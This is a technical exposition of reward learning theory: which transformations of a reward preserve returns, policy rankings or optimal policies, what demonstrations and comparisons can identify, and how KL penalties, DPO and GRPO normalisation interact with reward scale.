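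Suppose the short route leads to a north exit 75% of the time and to a south exit 25% of the time, and gives a reward of 8 at either exit. If we change the rewards to 10 at the north exit and 2 at the south exit, the average is still 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. The returns of individual episodes change, but each policy's expected return stays the same. Shaping can't produce this change, because both exits have potential 0, so shaping would add the same −Φ(A) to both rewards.

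Redistribution also lets us assign any reward to an impossible step. If the short route never leads to B, we can attach a reward of a million to that outcome without affecting any policy. But redistribution depends on the probabilities, so a learned reward can fail in a new environment where they differ. If the two exits became equally likely, the rewards of 10 and 2 would average 6 instead of 8.

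Many reward functions depend only on the state and the action, so they leave nothing to redistribute across next states. Shaping is still possible, but when the next state is random, the bonus γΦ(s′) varies with it, so the shaped reward may no longer depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate note that combining shaping with redistribution solves this. Shaping the reward first and then replacing the bonus with its average gives R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

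### The full class of changes that keep the ranking

Potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplying every reward by a positive constant all preserve the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment with a given discount, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if we can turn one into the other using these three transformations. We can apply them in any order. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

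The two-route example is too small to show what this theorem excludes. Its policies differ only in p, so every reward that favours the long route ranks them the same way. We can add a third choice at A that immediately ends the process in a crash and gives a reward of −100. The returns are then 9 for the long route, 8 for the short route and −100 for the crash.

Lowering the reward for the short route from 8 to −50 keeps the three routes in the same order, but a policy that chooses between routes at random can change rank. Tossing a coin between the long route and the crash has an expected return of −45.5, which is worse than the short route's original reward but better than its new one. A ranking of all policies therefore contains more information than a ranking of the routes.

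One direction of the theorem follows from what we already know. Redistribution leaves every expected return unchanged, shaping subtracts the same number from each, and scaling multiplies each by the same positive number. Together they turn each return J into aJ + b, with a positive, so the policies keep the same ranking.

The other direction uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each state-action pair has a count, which is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with each occurrence at step t weighted by γᵗ. The expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the average reward for that action in that state. For a policy that takes the long route with probability p and otherwise the short one, the counts are 1 − p for the short route, p for the step from A to B and 0.9p for the step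 from B to the end. The return is 8(1 − p) + 0 × p + 10 × 0.9p = 8 + p.

The argument then has two steps.

1. **Equal rankings mean that the returns differ only by aJ + b.** Any mixture of two policies' visit counts belongs to some policy. For any policy between the best and the worst, we can therefore find a mixture of the best and the worst that ties with it. Here the short route ties with a policy that takes the long route 108 times in 109 and crashes otherwise. Two rewards with the same ranking must agree on every such tie. They therefore place each policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, and the two sets of returns can differ only in their zero and their unit.
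2. **Equal returns mean that the rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution.** Scaling and shaping can remove the difference in unit and zero, so it remains to ask which rewards give exactly the same returns. The visit counts can't vary freely, because an agent can leave a state only after starting there or arriving there. This gives one equation for each state. If we multiply each state's equation by a potential Φ(s) and add them up, we get the cancellation behind the shaping theorem. Skalse and Abate show by counting dimensions that there are no other ways to change the average rewards without changing the returns. Any remaining difference keeps the average reward for each action, so it is redistribution.

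With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a policy has 30 free numbers, three for each state, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. There are 40 average rewards, and the returns of all policies fix 31 independent combinations of them. That leaves 9 independent directions in which the rewards can change without changing any policy's return. Shaping supplies 9 such directions, because there is one potential for each of the 10 states and the average starting potential must be 0 to keep the returns the same, so shaping accounts for all of them.

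In the same example, the ranking of policies determines little of the reward. With 10 possible next states, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Redistribution accounts for 360 dimensions of freedom and shaping for 10, according to the formulas in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025). Scaling adds one more. The ranking therefore fixes only 29 of the 400 dimensions.

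Skalse adds that if two rewards rank policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every distribution. None of the three changes depends on where the agent starts.

Expected return is on an interval scale when we only want to represent the ranking of policies, so ratios of differences between returns are meaningful but individual returns aren't. For example, shaping changes the long route's return from 9 to 4, but the short route's return is still 108/109 of the way from the crash's return to the long route's.

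### Same returns, same ranking, same best policies

Two rewards may give every policy the same return, rank all policies in the same order, or match only in which policies are best. For each case, the table applies one change to the reward in the three-route example.

| Change | Short | Crash | A to B | B to end | Returns: long, short, crash | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 8 | −100 | 0 | 10 | 9, 8, −100 | |
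| Shape with potentials 0 at A and 10 at B | 8 | −100 | 9 | 0 | 9, 8, −100 | all returns |
| Shape with potentials 5 at A and 20 at B, then double | 6 | −210 | 26 | −20 | 8, 6, −210 | the ranking of all policies |
| Swap the rewards for the short route and the crash | −100 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 9, −100, 8 | the best policy |

Equal returns allow only redistribution and shaping whose starting potential averages 0. An equal ranking also allows scaling and any starting potential.

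Agreement on the best policies allows much more. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly how much with what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A new reward R₂ has the same best policies as R₁ if and only if we can assign a number ψ(s) to each state so that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s) for every action a,

with equality exactly when a is a best action in s under R₁. In other words, we choose a new value for each state and set the rewards so that the best actions attain it. All the other actions can have any rewards that leave them below it, by however much or little. In the last row of the table, ψ is 9 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the end. The long route attains the 9, since 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the crash, at 8, stays below it.

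The proof uses the Bellman optimality equation, in which the best return from a state is the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state. The condition on ψ has the same form, so ψ(s) must be the best return from s under R₂. The actions that attain it are the best actions under R₂ and, by construction, also under R₁.

The condition must hold with equality for the best actions and for no others. A reward of 0 everywhere keeps the long route optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too, so someone who used it to choose a policy might choose the crash.

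The theorem requires only that the set of best actions stay the same, so the new reward can change how much worse the other actions are. In the last row of the table, the short route goes from 1 below the best return to 109 below it, although Skalse writes at one point that optimality-preserving transformations leave these shortfalls unchanged.

Agreement on the best policies would be enough if training always found one of them. Skalse and colleagues observe that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of doing so, and suggest that preserving the entire policy ordering may be prudent. Suppose the original reward in the table is the true one and the reward in the last row is the learned one. An agent trained on the learned reward might take the long route 90% of the time and crash 10% of the time. Its return is 8.9 under the learned reward, close to the maximum of 9, but −1.9 under the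 true reward. A policy that always crashes is the worst under the true reward, but its return under the learned reward is 99% of the way from the worst to the best.

If the learned reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, any change of policy that raises the learned return also raises the true return, though training may still be slow or stop early. A policy that is 99% of the way from worst to best by the learned reward is also 99% of the way by the true one.

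## What the training data can fix and what each use requires

Whether a learned reward ranks policies correctly depends partly on its training data. Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons leave different aspects of a reward undetermined, and some uses of the reward require less to be determined than others. Skalse and colleagues compare types of data and uses in a single framework.

Take one kind of data, such as demonstrations by an expert, and put two rewards in the same class if they would produce exactly the same data. However much data of this kind we collect, we can't tell which member of the class is the true reward. Now take a use, such as finding the best policy, and put two rewards in the same class if they give the same result. For this use, any reward in the true reward's class will do. Skalse and colleagues call each of these divisions an invariance partition. A data source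 f suffices for a use g if every class of f lies inside a single class of g:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Similarly, if we know the year someone was born, we can work out the decade, because each year lies inside one decade, but we can't work out the month.

This gives "admissible transformation" an exact meaning for rewards. A transformation is admissible for a data source if it turns a reward into another member of its class. A claim about the reward is meaningful for that source if it is true of all the members of a class or of none. The data therefore suffice for finding the best policy exactly when "this policy is best" is a meaningful claim for that source. Unlike Stevens's scale types, this definition covers potential shaping.

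### What each source leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is that the demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return still available after that action. The larger β is, the more reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. A third model, maximal causal entropy, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the return, which favours plans that still work after a mistake. Skalse gives the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes.

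An optimal demonstrator shows us only which actions are best, so the data can't rule out any optimality-preserving transformation, including the earlier swap of rewards between the short route and the crash. Even learning which actions are best requires a demonstrator who sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Otherwise, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

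Noisily rational behaviour fixes much more. In the two-route example with β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the long route 73% of the time because that route's return is 1 higher. We can recover this difference from the odds, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Shaping and successor redistribution preserve the differences between the returns of the actions in a state, so they don't affect the odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only undetectable changes, both for Boltzmann-rational agents and for those that maximise causal entropy. If we know β, we can even detect a doubling of the rewards, because the agent would then take the long route 88% of the time.

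Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices have found nearly the same result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021), and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to infinitely many states and actions. A common way to get a unique answer is to add a constraint that only one member of each class satisfies, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. Such a constraint is a convention and adds no information about the demonstrator. Knowledge about the reward itself can help. For example, if we know that the reward depends only on the current state, then under some dynamics the same behaviour determines it up to an additive constant.

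People can also evaluate behaviour. If someone tells us the exact return of every complete path, the only shaping we can't rule out has a potential of 0 at every starting state. If people instead compare complete paths, with the errors that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, we learn only the differences between returns, so the potential can be any number at the starting states as long as it is the same for all of them.

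For a language model, each prompt is a starting state. If people also compared answers to different prompts, the theorem about complete paths would apply, and only one constant would remain undetermined for the whole reward model, instead of one for each prompt.

Noisy comparisons of fragments fix the reward for every possible step, because a fragment may be a single step or no steps at all, with a return of 0. If people prefer a step to the empty fragment with probability P, the step's reward is (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). In practice, though, nobody shows people an empty fragment. If all the fragments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes both returns equally, so it doesn't affect the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

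People could also choose between lotteries over paths, such as a 75% chance of one path and a 25% chance of another. If they always choose the lottery with the higher expected return, a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that their choices determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation. The reward is then determined up to positive scaling and any shaping with equal potentials at all starting states.

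The table lists these results for an agent that can reach every state. It leaves out the rewards for impossible steps, which are always undetermined. The three uses are finding the best policies, ranking all policies, and training with a fixed-weight entropy bonus, which works much like a KL penalty.

| Source | Changes it leaves open | Uses that tolerate them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns or noisy comparisons of fragments | none | all three |
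| Exact returns of complete paths | shaping with a starting potential of 0 | all three |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | shaping with equal starting potentials | all three |
| Noisily rational behaviour | any shaping, and redistribution | all three |
| Preferences between lotteries | shaping with equal starting potentials, and scaling | best policies and ranking |
| Optimal behaviour | all optimality-preserving transformations | best policies |
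| Noiseless comparisons of complete paths | at least shaping with equal starting potentials, and scaling (the full class is unknown) | none for certain |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order and keeps 0 at 0 | none for certain |

Lotteries don't determine the reward's unit, which is a problem for the entropy bonus only because its weight is fixed. Someone who tunes the weight afterwards can compensate for this.

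### Why mistakes are informative

Comparisons from someone who always prefers the better path may not settle even which policy is best. Take the short route with two exits again (north 75% of the time, south 25%), but with rewards of 11 and 2. Its expected return is 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.75, so the long route, at 9, is better. If we raise the reward at the south exit from 2 to 8, the short route's expected return becomes 10.25, and it is now the better one. In both cases, the north exit beats the long route, and the long route beats the south exit. The person would therefore give the same answers in both cases, even about fragments.

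A person who makes Bradley–Terry mistakes would answer differently under the two rewards. Under the first, the long route scores 7 points more than the south exit, so this person chooses it 99.9% of the time. Under the second, it scores only 1 point more, and they choose it 73% of the time. We can therefore use the frequency of mistakes to work out how far apart the two paths are, which we need to know to average over the exits. A single question about lotteries would also be enough: would you rather have the long route, or a 75% chance of the north exit and a 25% chance of the south exit?

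In general, noiseless comparisons can't contain more information than noisy ones. If we know how often people choose each path, we know which is better, because they choose it more than half the time. But we can't work out the frequencies from knowing only which path is better. For the same reason, a perfect demonstrator teaches us less than a slightly unreliable one.

We can infer the size of reward differences from people's choices only if mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, and we know how the error rate depends on the difference. If people got 10% of all pairs wrong, however much the two paths differed in reward, we could infer only the order of the paths. Even when we can infer the size of the differences, choice frequencies may not measure how much something matters to people.

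Noiseless comparisons of fragments can sometimes determine more than an order. Suppose an environment has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and γ = 0.9. Taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which ties with taking the second action once. Any reward that fits this tie must make the second action's reward 1.9 times the first's, so only the scale of the rewards is undetermined.

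### Combining sources

Two sources may differ in which rewards they let us distinguish. Suppose one expert tells us the expected return that follows each action in each state, and another tells us the exact return of every complete path. We need the second expert to tell whether the exits have rewards of 11 and 2 or 8.75 each, because the expected returns are the same in both cases. But the second expert can't help us distinguish long-route rewards of 0 and 10 from rewards of 9 and 0, since both give the same return from A. The first expert can, because the expected return from B is 10 in one case and 0 in the other.

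Together, the two experts determine the reward for every possible step. A change that neither reveals would have to be potential shaping with a bonus that averages 0 for every action, so Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)]. The largest absolute value of the potential would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if all the potentials are 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources narrows down the reward more than either does alone if each has information the other lacks.

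They add that most sources have similar gaps in a single environment, so varying the environment may help more. In the original two-route example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9 takes the long route 73% of the time. If r₁ is the reward for the short route, r₂ the reward for the step from A to B and r₃ the reward for the last step, then r₂ + 0.9r₃ − r₁ = 1. Suppose we also see the agent choose with γ = 0.8, perhaps because the process is now more likely to end early, and it takes each route half the time. Then r₂ + 0.8r₃ − r₁ = 0, and subtracting the equations gives r₃ = 10. We couldn't have learned this from either discount alone, because shaping can give the last step any reward.

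*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to games, where each player's reward can also be only partly recovered. The learner's behaviour creates different environments for the other player, and the learner tries to recover only what matters strategically.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorems assume we know every choice frequency exactly, which would take infinite data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, a reward lead of 7 produces about one mistake in 1,100 comparisons, and a lead of 8 about one in 3,000. Telling these two leads apart directly would take thousands of answers about the same pair.

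Small rewards are also hard to infer. If we multiply the rewards in the two-route example by 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the long route 50.25% of the time. Multiplying them by −0.01 instead reverses the ranking of policies, but only lowers this to 49.75%. We would need about 160,000 observed choices for either figure to be two standard errors away from 50%. Skalse proves that such cases prevent any continuous model of behaviour from guaranteeing a good inference for every reward when the observed policy has even tiny errors. He considers rewards this close to zero unlikely and suggests excluding them.

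A wrong model of human behaviour is more troubling, since more data won't correct it. Suppose people's behaviour follows one model, g, but the algorithm assumes another, f. With enough data, the algorithm finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if f were true. Skalse and Abate show that if f would have sufficed for a given use had it been correct, the mistake is harmless for that use exactly when, for every reward, g produces the behaviour that f would produce from a version of that reward changed only in ways that don't matter for that use.

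A wrong value of β passes this test if we want to rank policies. If the true value is 2 and we assume 1, we see the agent take the long route 88% of the time and infer a lead of 2 instead of 1. The learned reward is twice the true one, so it ranks policies the same way. Skalse proves that this is the only kind of mistake the Boltzmann model tolerates for ranking policies. The causal entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on its entropy bonus. If we need only the best policies, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The model of a perfect demonstrator tolerates no mistakes, even for this use.

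A small error in the assumed discount can produce a learned reward that reverses a person's preference. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 takes the long route 73% of the time, but the algorithm assumes γ = 0.91 and looks for a reward that gives the long route a lead of 1 at that discount. One such reward gives 909 for the short route, 0 for the step from A to B and 1,000 for the last step, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. At the person's actual discount, the long route is worth only 900 under this reward, so the learned reward favours the short route. Skalse proves that an error in the discount, however small, rules out any guarantee that the learned reward is closer to the true one than half the maximum distance. This holds whenever the agent's actions affect where it goes next, and an error in the assumed dynamics has the same effect.

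This is a worst-case result. An algorithm biased toward small rewards would avoid the 909 and 1,000, although the data don't rule them out. Skalse also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the models improve. Still, there are good reasons to expect a wrong discount in practice. Standard models assume that people discount by a constant factor at each step, but research on human choice suggests they don't. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that we can't simply infer the discount from the same behaviour either, because without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine a person's reward, discount and beliefs about the dynamics together. We can sometimes infer beliefs if we already know the reward, as with a server who simply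 wants to win the game.

Comparisons have a weakness similar to the one these theorems identify in demonstrations. In the earlier example with exit rewards of 11 and 2, the long route is better by 0.25. If people answer 10% of questions at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they prefer the north exit to the long route 84% of the time, and the long route to the south exit 95% of the time. Someone who applies the plain Bradley–Terry formula to these two figures infers leads of 1.68 and 2.93, when the true leads are 2 and 7. The inferred rewards still rank the three paths correctly, but they wrongly make the short route seem better by 0.75 × 1.68 − 0.25 × 2.93 ≈ 0.53.

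### Choosing when several rewards fit

With the framework of Skalse and colleagues, we can determine whether a data source suffices for a use, but not how much we might lose if it doesn't. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object to this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and add that sufficiency is hard to check except in simple cases. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever minimizes the worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit.

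Suppose we have narrowed the south exit's reward to either 2 or 8. The short route is then either 0.25 worse than the long route or 1.25 better. If we pick one of the two rewards arbitrarily and follow it, we could lose up to 1.25. If we take the short route five times in six, we lose about 0.21 on average in either case, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the use. If it is too large, we need more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

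The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that fit the feedback, and uses the midpoint as its estimate. In a small simulation, an agent drives along a three-lane road past balls, squares and triangles, to which a person has assigned hidden values. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. The true difference in return between always steering right and always steering left is 0.39, but differences from −0.62 to 1.02 fit the feedback. Rob-ReL's estimate is 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

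The interval contains both positive and negative numbers, so the six pieces of feedback didn't even settle which policy Alice prefers. An algorithm that reported only its best guess would have hidden this. The width of the interval also depends on the assumption that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Noiseless comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, so without such a limit they could allow arbitrarily large differences. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among those that fit the feedback. If we misdescribe how Alice's choices relate to her values, we may exclude her true reward, and then the bound of 0.82 is no longer guaranteed.

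## Multiplying a reward and adding a constant

Multiplying a learned reward by a positive constant and adding another constant, which is called a positive affine transformation, does not always preserve what matters for alignment, and other transformations sometimes do. The common rule that a reward is defined only up to a positive affine transformation comes from a theorem about choices between lotteries.

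### Where the rule comes from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person choosing between lotteries, where each lottery assigns a known probability to every possible outcome. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, list the conditions that the person's preferences must meet. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons never go in a circle. If lottery x is better than y and y is better than z, some mixture of x and z is as good as y. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better. Under these conditions, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

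We can find these utilities for the three-route example, where the long route returns 9, the short route 8 and the crash −100. We set the utility of the crash to 0 and that of the long route to 1. We then offer the person a choice between the short route and a gamble between the long route and the crash, and vary the odds until they are indifferent. This happens when the gamble gives the long route with probability 108/109, so the short route has utility 108/109. If we had set the first two utilities to −100 and 9 instead, the same odds would have given the short route a utility of 8. Once we choose two utilities, the person's preferences determine the rest. Choosing different values for those two multiplies all the utilities by a positive constant and adds a constant, and no other change fits the same preferences.

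The outcomes here are complete paths, so the theorem is about returns. Adding a constant to every return isn't always the same as adding a constant to the reward at each step.

### A constant at every step

Suppose episodes never end, and we add c to the reward for every step. This adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding c is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

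If episodes can end, an agent that finishes early collects the constant fewer times. In the two-route example, subtracting 2 from every step gives these returns:

- short route: 8 − 2 = 6
- long route: (0 − 2) + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 5.2

The original returns were 8 and 9, so the better route has changed. Adding c changes the short route's return by c and the long route's by 1.9c, so the long route leads by 1 + 0.9c. The short route is better for any c below about −1.11.

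Adding a positive constant can also change the best policy. Suppose the agent can wait at A for as long as it likes, with a reward of 0 for each step. Under the original rewards, waiting only delays the return of 9. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the long route returns 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, but waiting forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy never finishes the task.

The shaping theorem doesn't apply here because it requires terminal states to have potential 0, while adding a constant requires the same nonzero potential in every state. As before, continuing to subtract the constant forever after the episode ends would restore the long route's lead of 1. A constant is also harmless if every episode has the same number of steps.

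Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to the reward, so researchers have to choose it. The choice makes no difference for an agent that always acts for a fixed time, but it may determine whether an agent that can end the episode benefits from doing so.

This problem doesn't arise for language models if one score covers a whole answer. If we score each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, adding 0.01 to each score raises the total for a 500-token answer by 4 points more than for a 100-token one. Discounting would reduce this difference, but language-model training usually doesn't use it.

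### The exchange between reward scale and β

When training includes a KL penalty, multiplying the reward changes the best policy. To see why, write π* for the policy π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z that solves the penalised objective. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective for a single prompt, we get

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π*. The reward enters π* only through r/β. Doubling the reward therefore changes π* in the same way as halving β, and doubling both leaves π* unchanged.

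In the earlier example, two answers with rewards 1 and 0 are equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 1. Doubling the rewards raises the better answer's probability from 73% to 88%, and doubling β as well returns it to 73%.

We could also limit how far the policy may move from the reference and let β adjust. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies this version, with a limit on the average divergence. The 73% policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference, and the 88% policy has a KL divergence of 0.33. If the limit is 0.11, doubling the rewards also doubles the β needed to meet it, so the best policy still gives the better answer 73% of the time.

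Whitfill and Slocum note that a penalty and a budget are interchangeable for any one reward, because each β leads to some divergence. But rescaling the reward changes the divergence that a given β leads to. When Whitfill and Slocum compared training on two kinds of human feedback, they rescaled one to match the standard deviation of the other, so that the penalty had a comparable effect in both. Early training systems often adjusted β to reach a target divergence, but according to Lambert most now keep it fixed. The scale of a learned reward therefore matters in most current systems.

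A budget removes the effect of a multiplier only if the multiplier is the same for all prompts. Suppose there are two prompts like the one above, with an average budget of 0.11, so that the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time on both. If we double the rewards for the first prompt only, the best policy uses more of the budget on that prompt, and gives the better answer 78% of the time on the first prompt and 66% on the second.

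### One multiplier, many shifts

Whitfill and Slocum extend the lottery theorem to preferences between whole language models. A model gives a lottery over answers for each prompt. If someone's preferences between models meet the earlier conditions, there is a reward r such that the person prefers the model with the higher total expected reward, summed over prompts. A theorem in their appendix shows how much freedom this leaves. Two rewards represent the same preferences if and only if

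r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a positive.

All prompts share the multiplier a, but each can have its own shift b(x).

Shifting and scaling the reward preserves the ranking of models, because the shifts add the same total to every model and the multiplier scales all the totals equally. The converse follows from the earlier argument about mixtures of policies. If both rewards rank all models alike, their totals can differ only in zero point and unit, so any difference between totals under r₁ is *a* times the corresponding difference under r₂.

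If a model's answer to a single prompt x changes from y to y′, the change in the total under r₁ must be a times the change under r₂. So r₁ − a · r₂ is the same for y and y′, and therefore for every answer to x. This common value is b(x).

In an example from the same paper, model A avoids a serious medical error that model B makes, so its reward on that prompt is higher by 100. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, and its reward is higher by 0.2 on each. Model A is therefore ahead by 100 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 99.6. Adding 50 to the reward for every answer to the medical prompt raises both models' totals equally, and doubling every reward doubles the lead. But multiplying the rewards for the medical prompt alone by 0.001 shrinks the gap on that prompt to 0.1 and puts model B ahead by 0.3, even though the better answer to each prompt is still the same.

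Whitfill and Slocum overlook this restriction when they process their own data. They asked labelers how much they would pay for a better answer, then divided each labeler's figures by that labeler's standard deviation, citing the theorem to justify this. But the theorem allows only one multiplier for the whole reward. Their five labelers judged separate samples, so using five divisors can change how much some prompts count relative to others. This may be reasonable if a dollar means different things to different labelers, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption.

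### What pairwise choices leave free

Bradley–Terry comparisons leave only the shifts free, because the formula ties each gap between rewards to a particular choice frequency.

Kallus considers what we can learn without knowing this formula, assuming only that some increasing function turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. We then can't determine the unit of reward, as in Thurstone's model when the amount of noise is unknown, but we may still be able to compare gaps. If people choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, the two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large as either. Kallus shows that with enough such comparisons, the choices determine the reward up to one shared multiplier and a shift for each prompt, which is enough to find the best policy under a divergence budget. With only two answers per prompt, we could learn which prompts had the larger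 gaps but not how much larger.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the free shifts to train a policy without a separate reward model. Its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a prompt-dependent shift, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under a KL penalty. If we write the reward in terms of that policy, we get

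r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But β log Z(x) is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO therefore drops it and treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward. Training adjusts π directly, with the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

This works because every equivalence class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π₀). With a 50/50 reference and β = 1, subtracting log Z turns rewards of 1 and 0, or of 101 and 100, into 0.38 and −0.62. Rewards of 2 and 0 become 0.57 and −1.43, which belong to a different class and lead to the 88% policy.

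A shift must apply to every answer to a prompt, including answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, equally likely under the reference policy, and people compare only A and B, choosing A 73% of the time. Any policy that gives A about 2.7 times as often as B fits these comparisons perfectly, even if it gives C 90% of the time. Lambert describes a similar problem in practice. DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely, though it reduces the rejected ones more, and researchers have suggested that this raises the probability of behaviour outside the training data.

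Shifts also complicate comparisons between prompts. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer equally well when two prompts differ only in the race or gender they mention and that difference doesn't affect what a good answer is. One approach is to train the model until its average reward is the same for both prompts. But if the answers average 2.0 when the prompt mentions a woman and 2.5 when it mentions a man, the difference could be a shift in the reward model rather than a difference in quality. Demir and colleagues therefore also tried rewriting the answers about the man to refer to a woman and scoring both sets under the woman's prompt, so that any shift affects both sets equally. They did the same in the other direction.

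### Standardising within each prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, removes even more of the reward's scale. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts each answer's reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If we replace every reward r with a(x) · r + b(x), the subtraction removes b(x) and the division removes a(x), so each prompt can have its own positive multiplier and shift without changing the advantages. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) proves this for a version of GRPO that scores individual steps of reasoning.

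*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that for groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the gap between the two rewards. In larger groups, it also keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. For example, rewards of 100, 50 and 0 give different advantages from 100, 90 and 0, but the same advantages as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

We can see what this discards by returning to models A and B, with gaps of 100, 0.2 and 0.2 on the three prompts. Suppose a policy starts halfway between answering all three prompts like A and answering them all like B, and training can only move it towards one or the other. The table shows A's lead on each prompt under three treatments of the reward. Training moves the policy towards A if A's total lead is positive and towards B if it is negative.

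| Treatment of the reward | Medical prompt | First style prompt | Second style prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each prompt's average | 100 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 99.6 |
| Then divide by one standard deviation for all prompts | 3.46 | −0.007 | −0.007 | 3.45 |
| Or divide by each prompt's own standard deviation | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With separate divisors, the policy learns to make the medical error in exchange for two small improvements in style. A shared divisor removes only the changes that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem allows, so the policy still moves towards A. Separate divisors would still lead to the best answer on all three prompts if training could improve each answer independently. They cause a problem when improving one answer makes another worse, or when there isn't enough training to improve them all.

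Dividing each problem's rewards by their own standard deviation can change the ranking of policies even when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that GRPO's average update for that problem is the ordinary update divided by this number. Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, these updates increase the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. A policy that solves each of two problems 60% of the time has a higher average success rate than one that solves the first every time and the second 15% of the time (60% against 57.5%), but a lower average of 2 arcsin √p (1.77 against 1.97).

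The division can also undo scaling that a designer chose. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that multiplies 0-or-1 rewards by a different amount for each prompt. GRPO cancels these multipliers, but they remain if we subtract the average reward without dividing.

Standardisation can also magnify a small bonus. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, so their main rewards are equal, and a bonus adds 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. After standardisation these become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and bonuses ten times smaller would give the same values. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small bonus based on their own predictions. Changing its coefficient over a tenfold range made no difference, and training collapsed every time. The shaping theorem didn't apply to this bonus, which resembled potential shaping but used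 a potential that depended on the policy.

### The case for separate divisors

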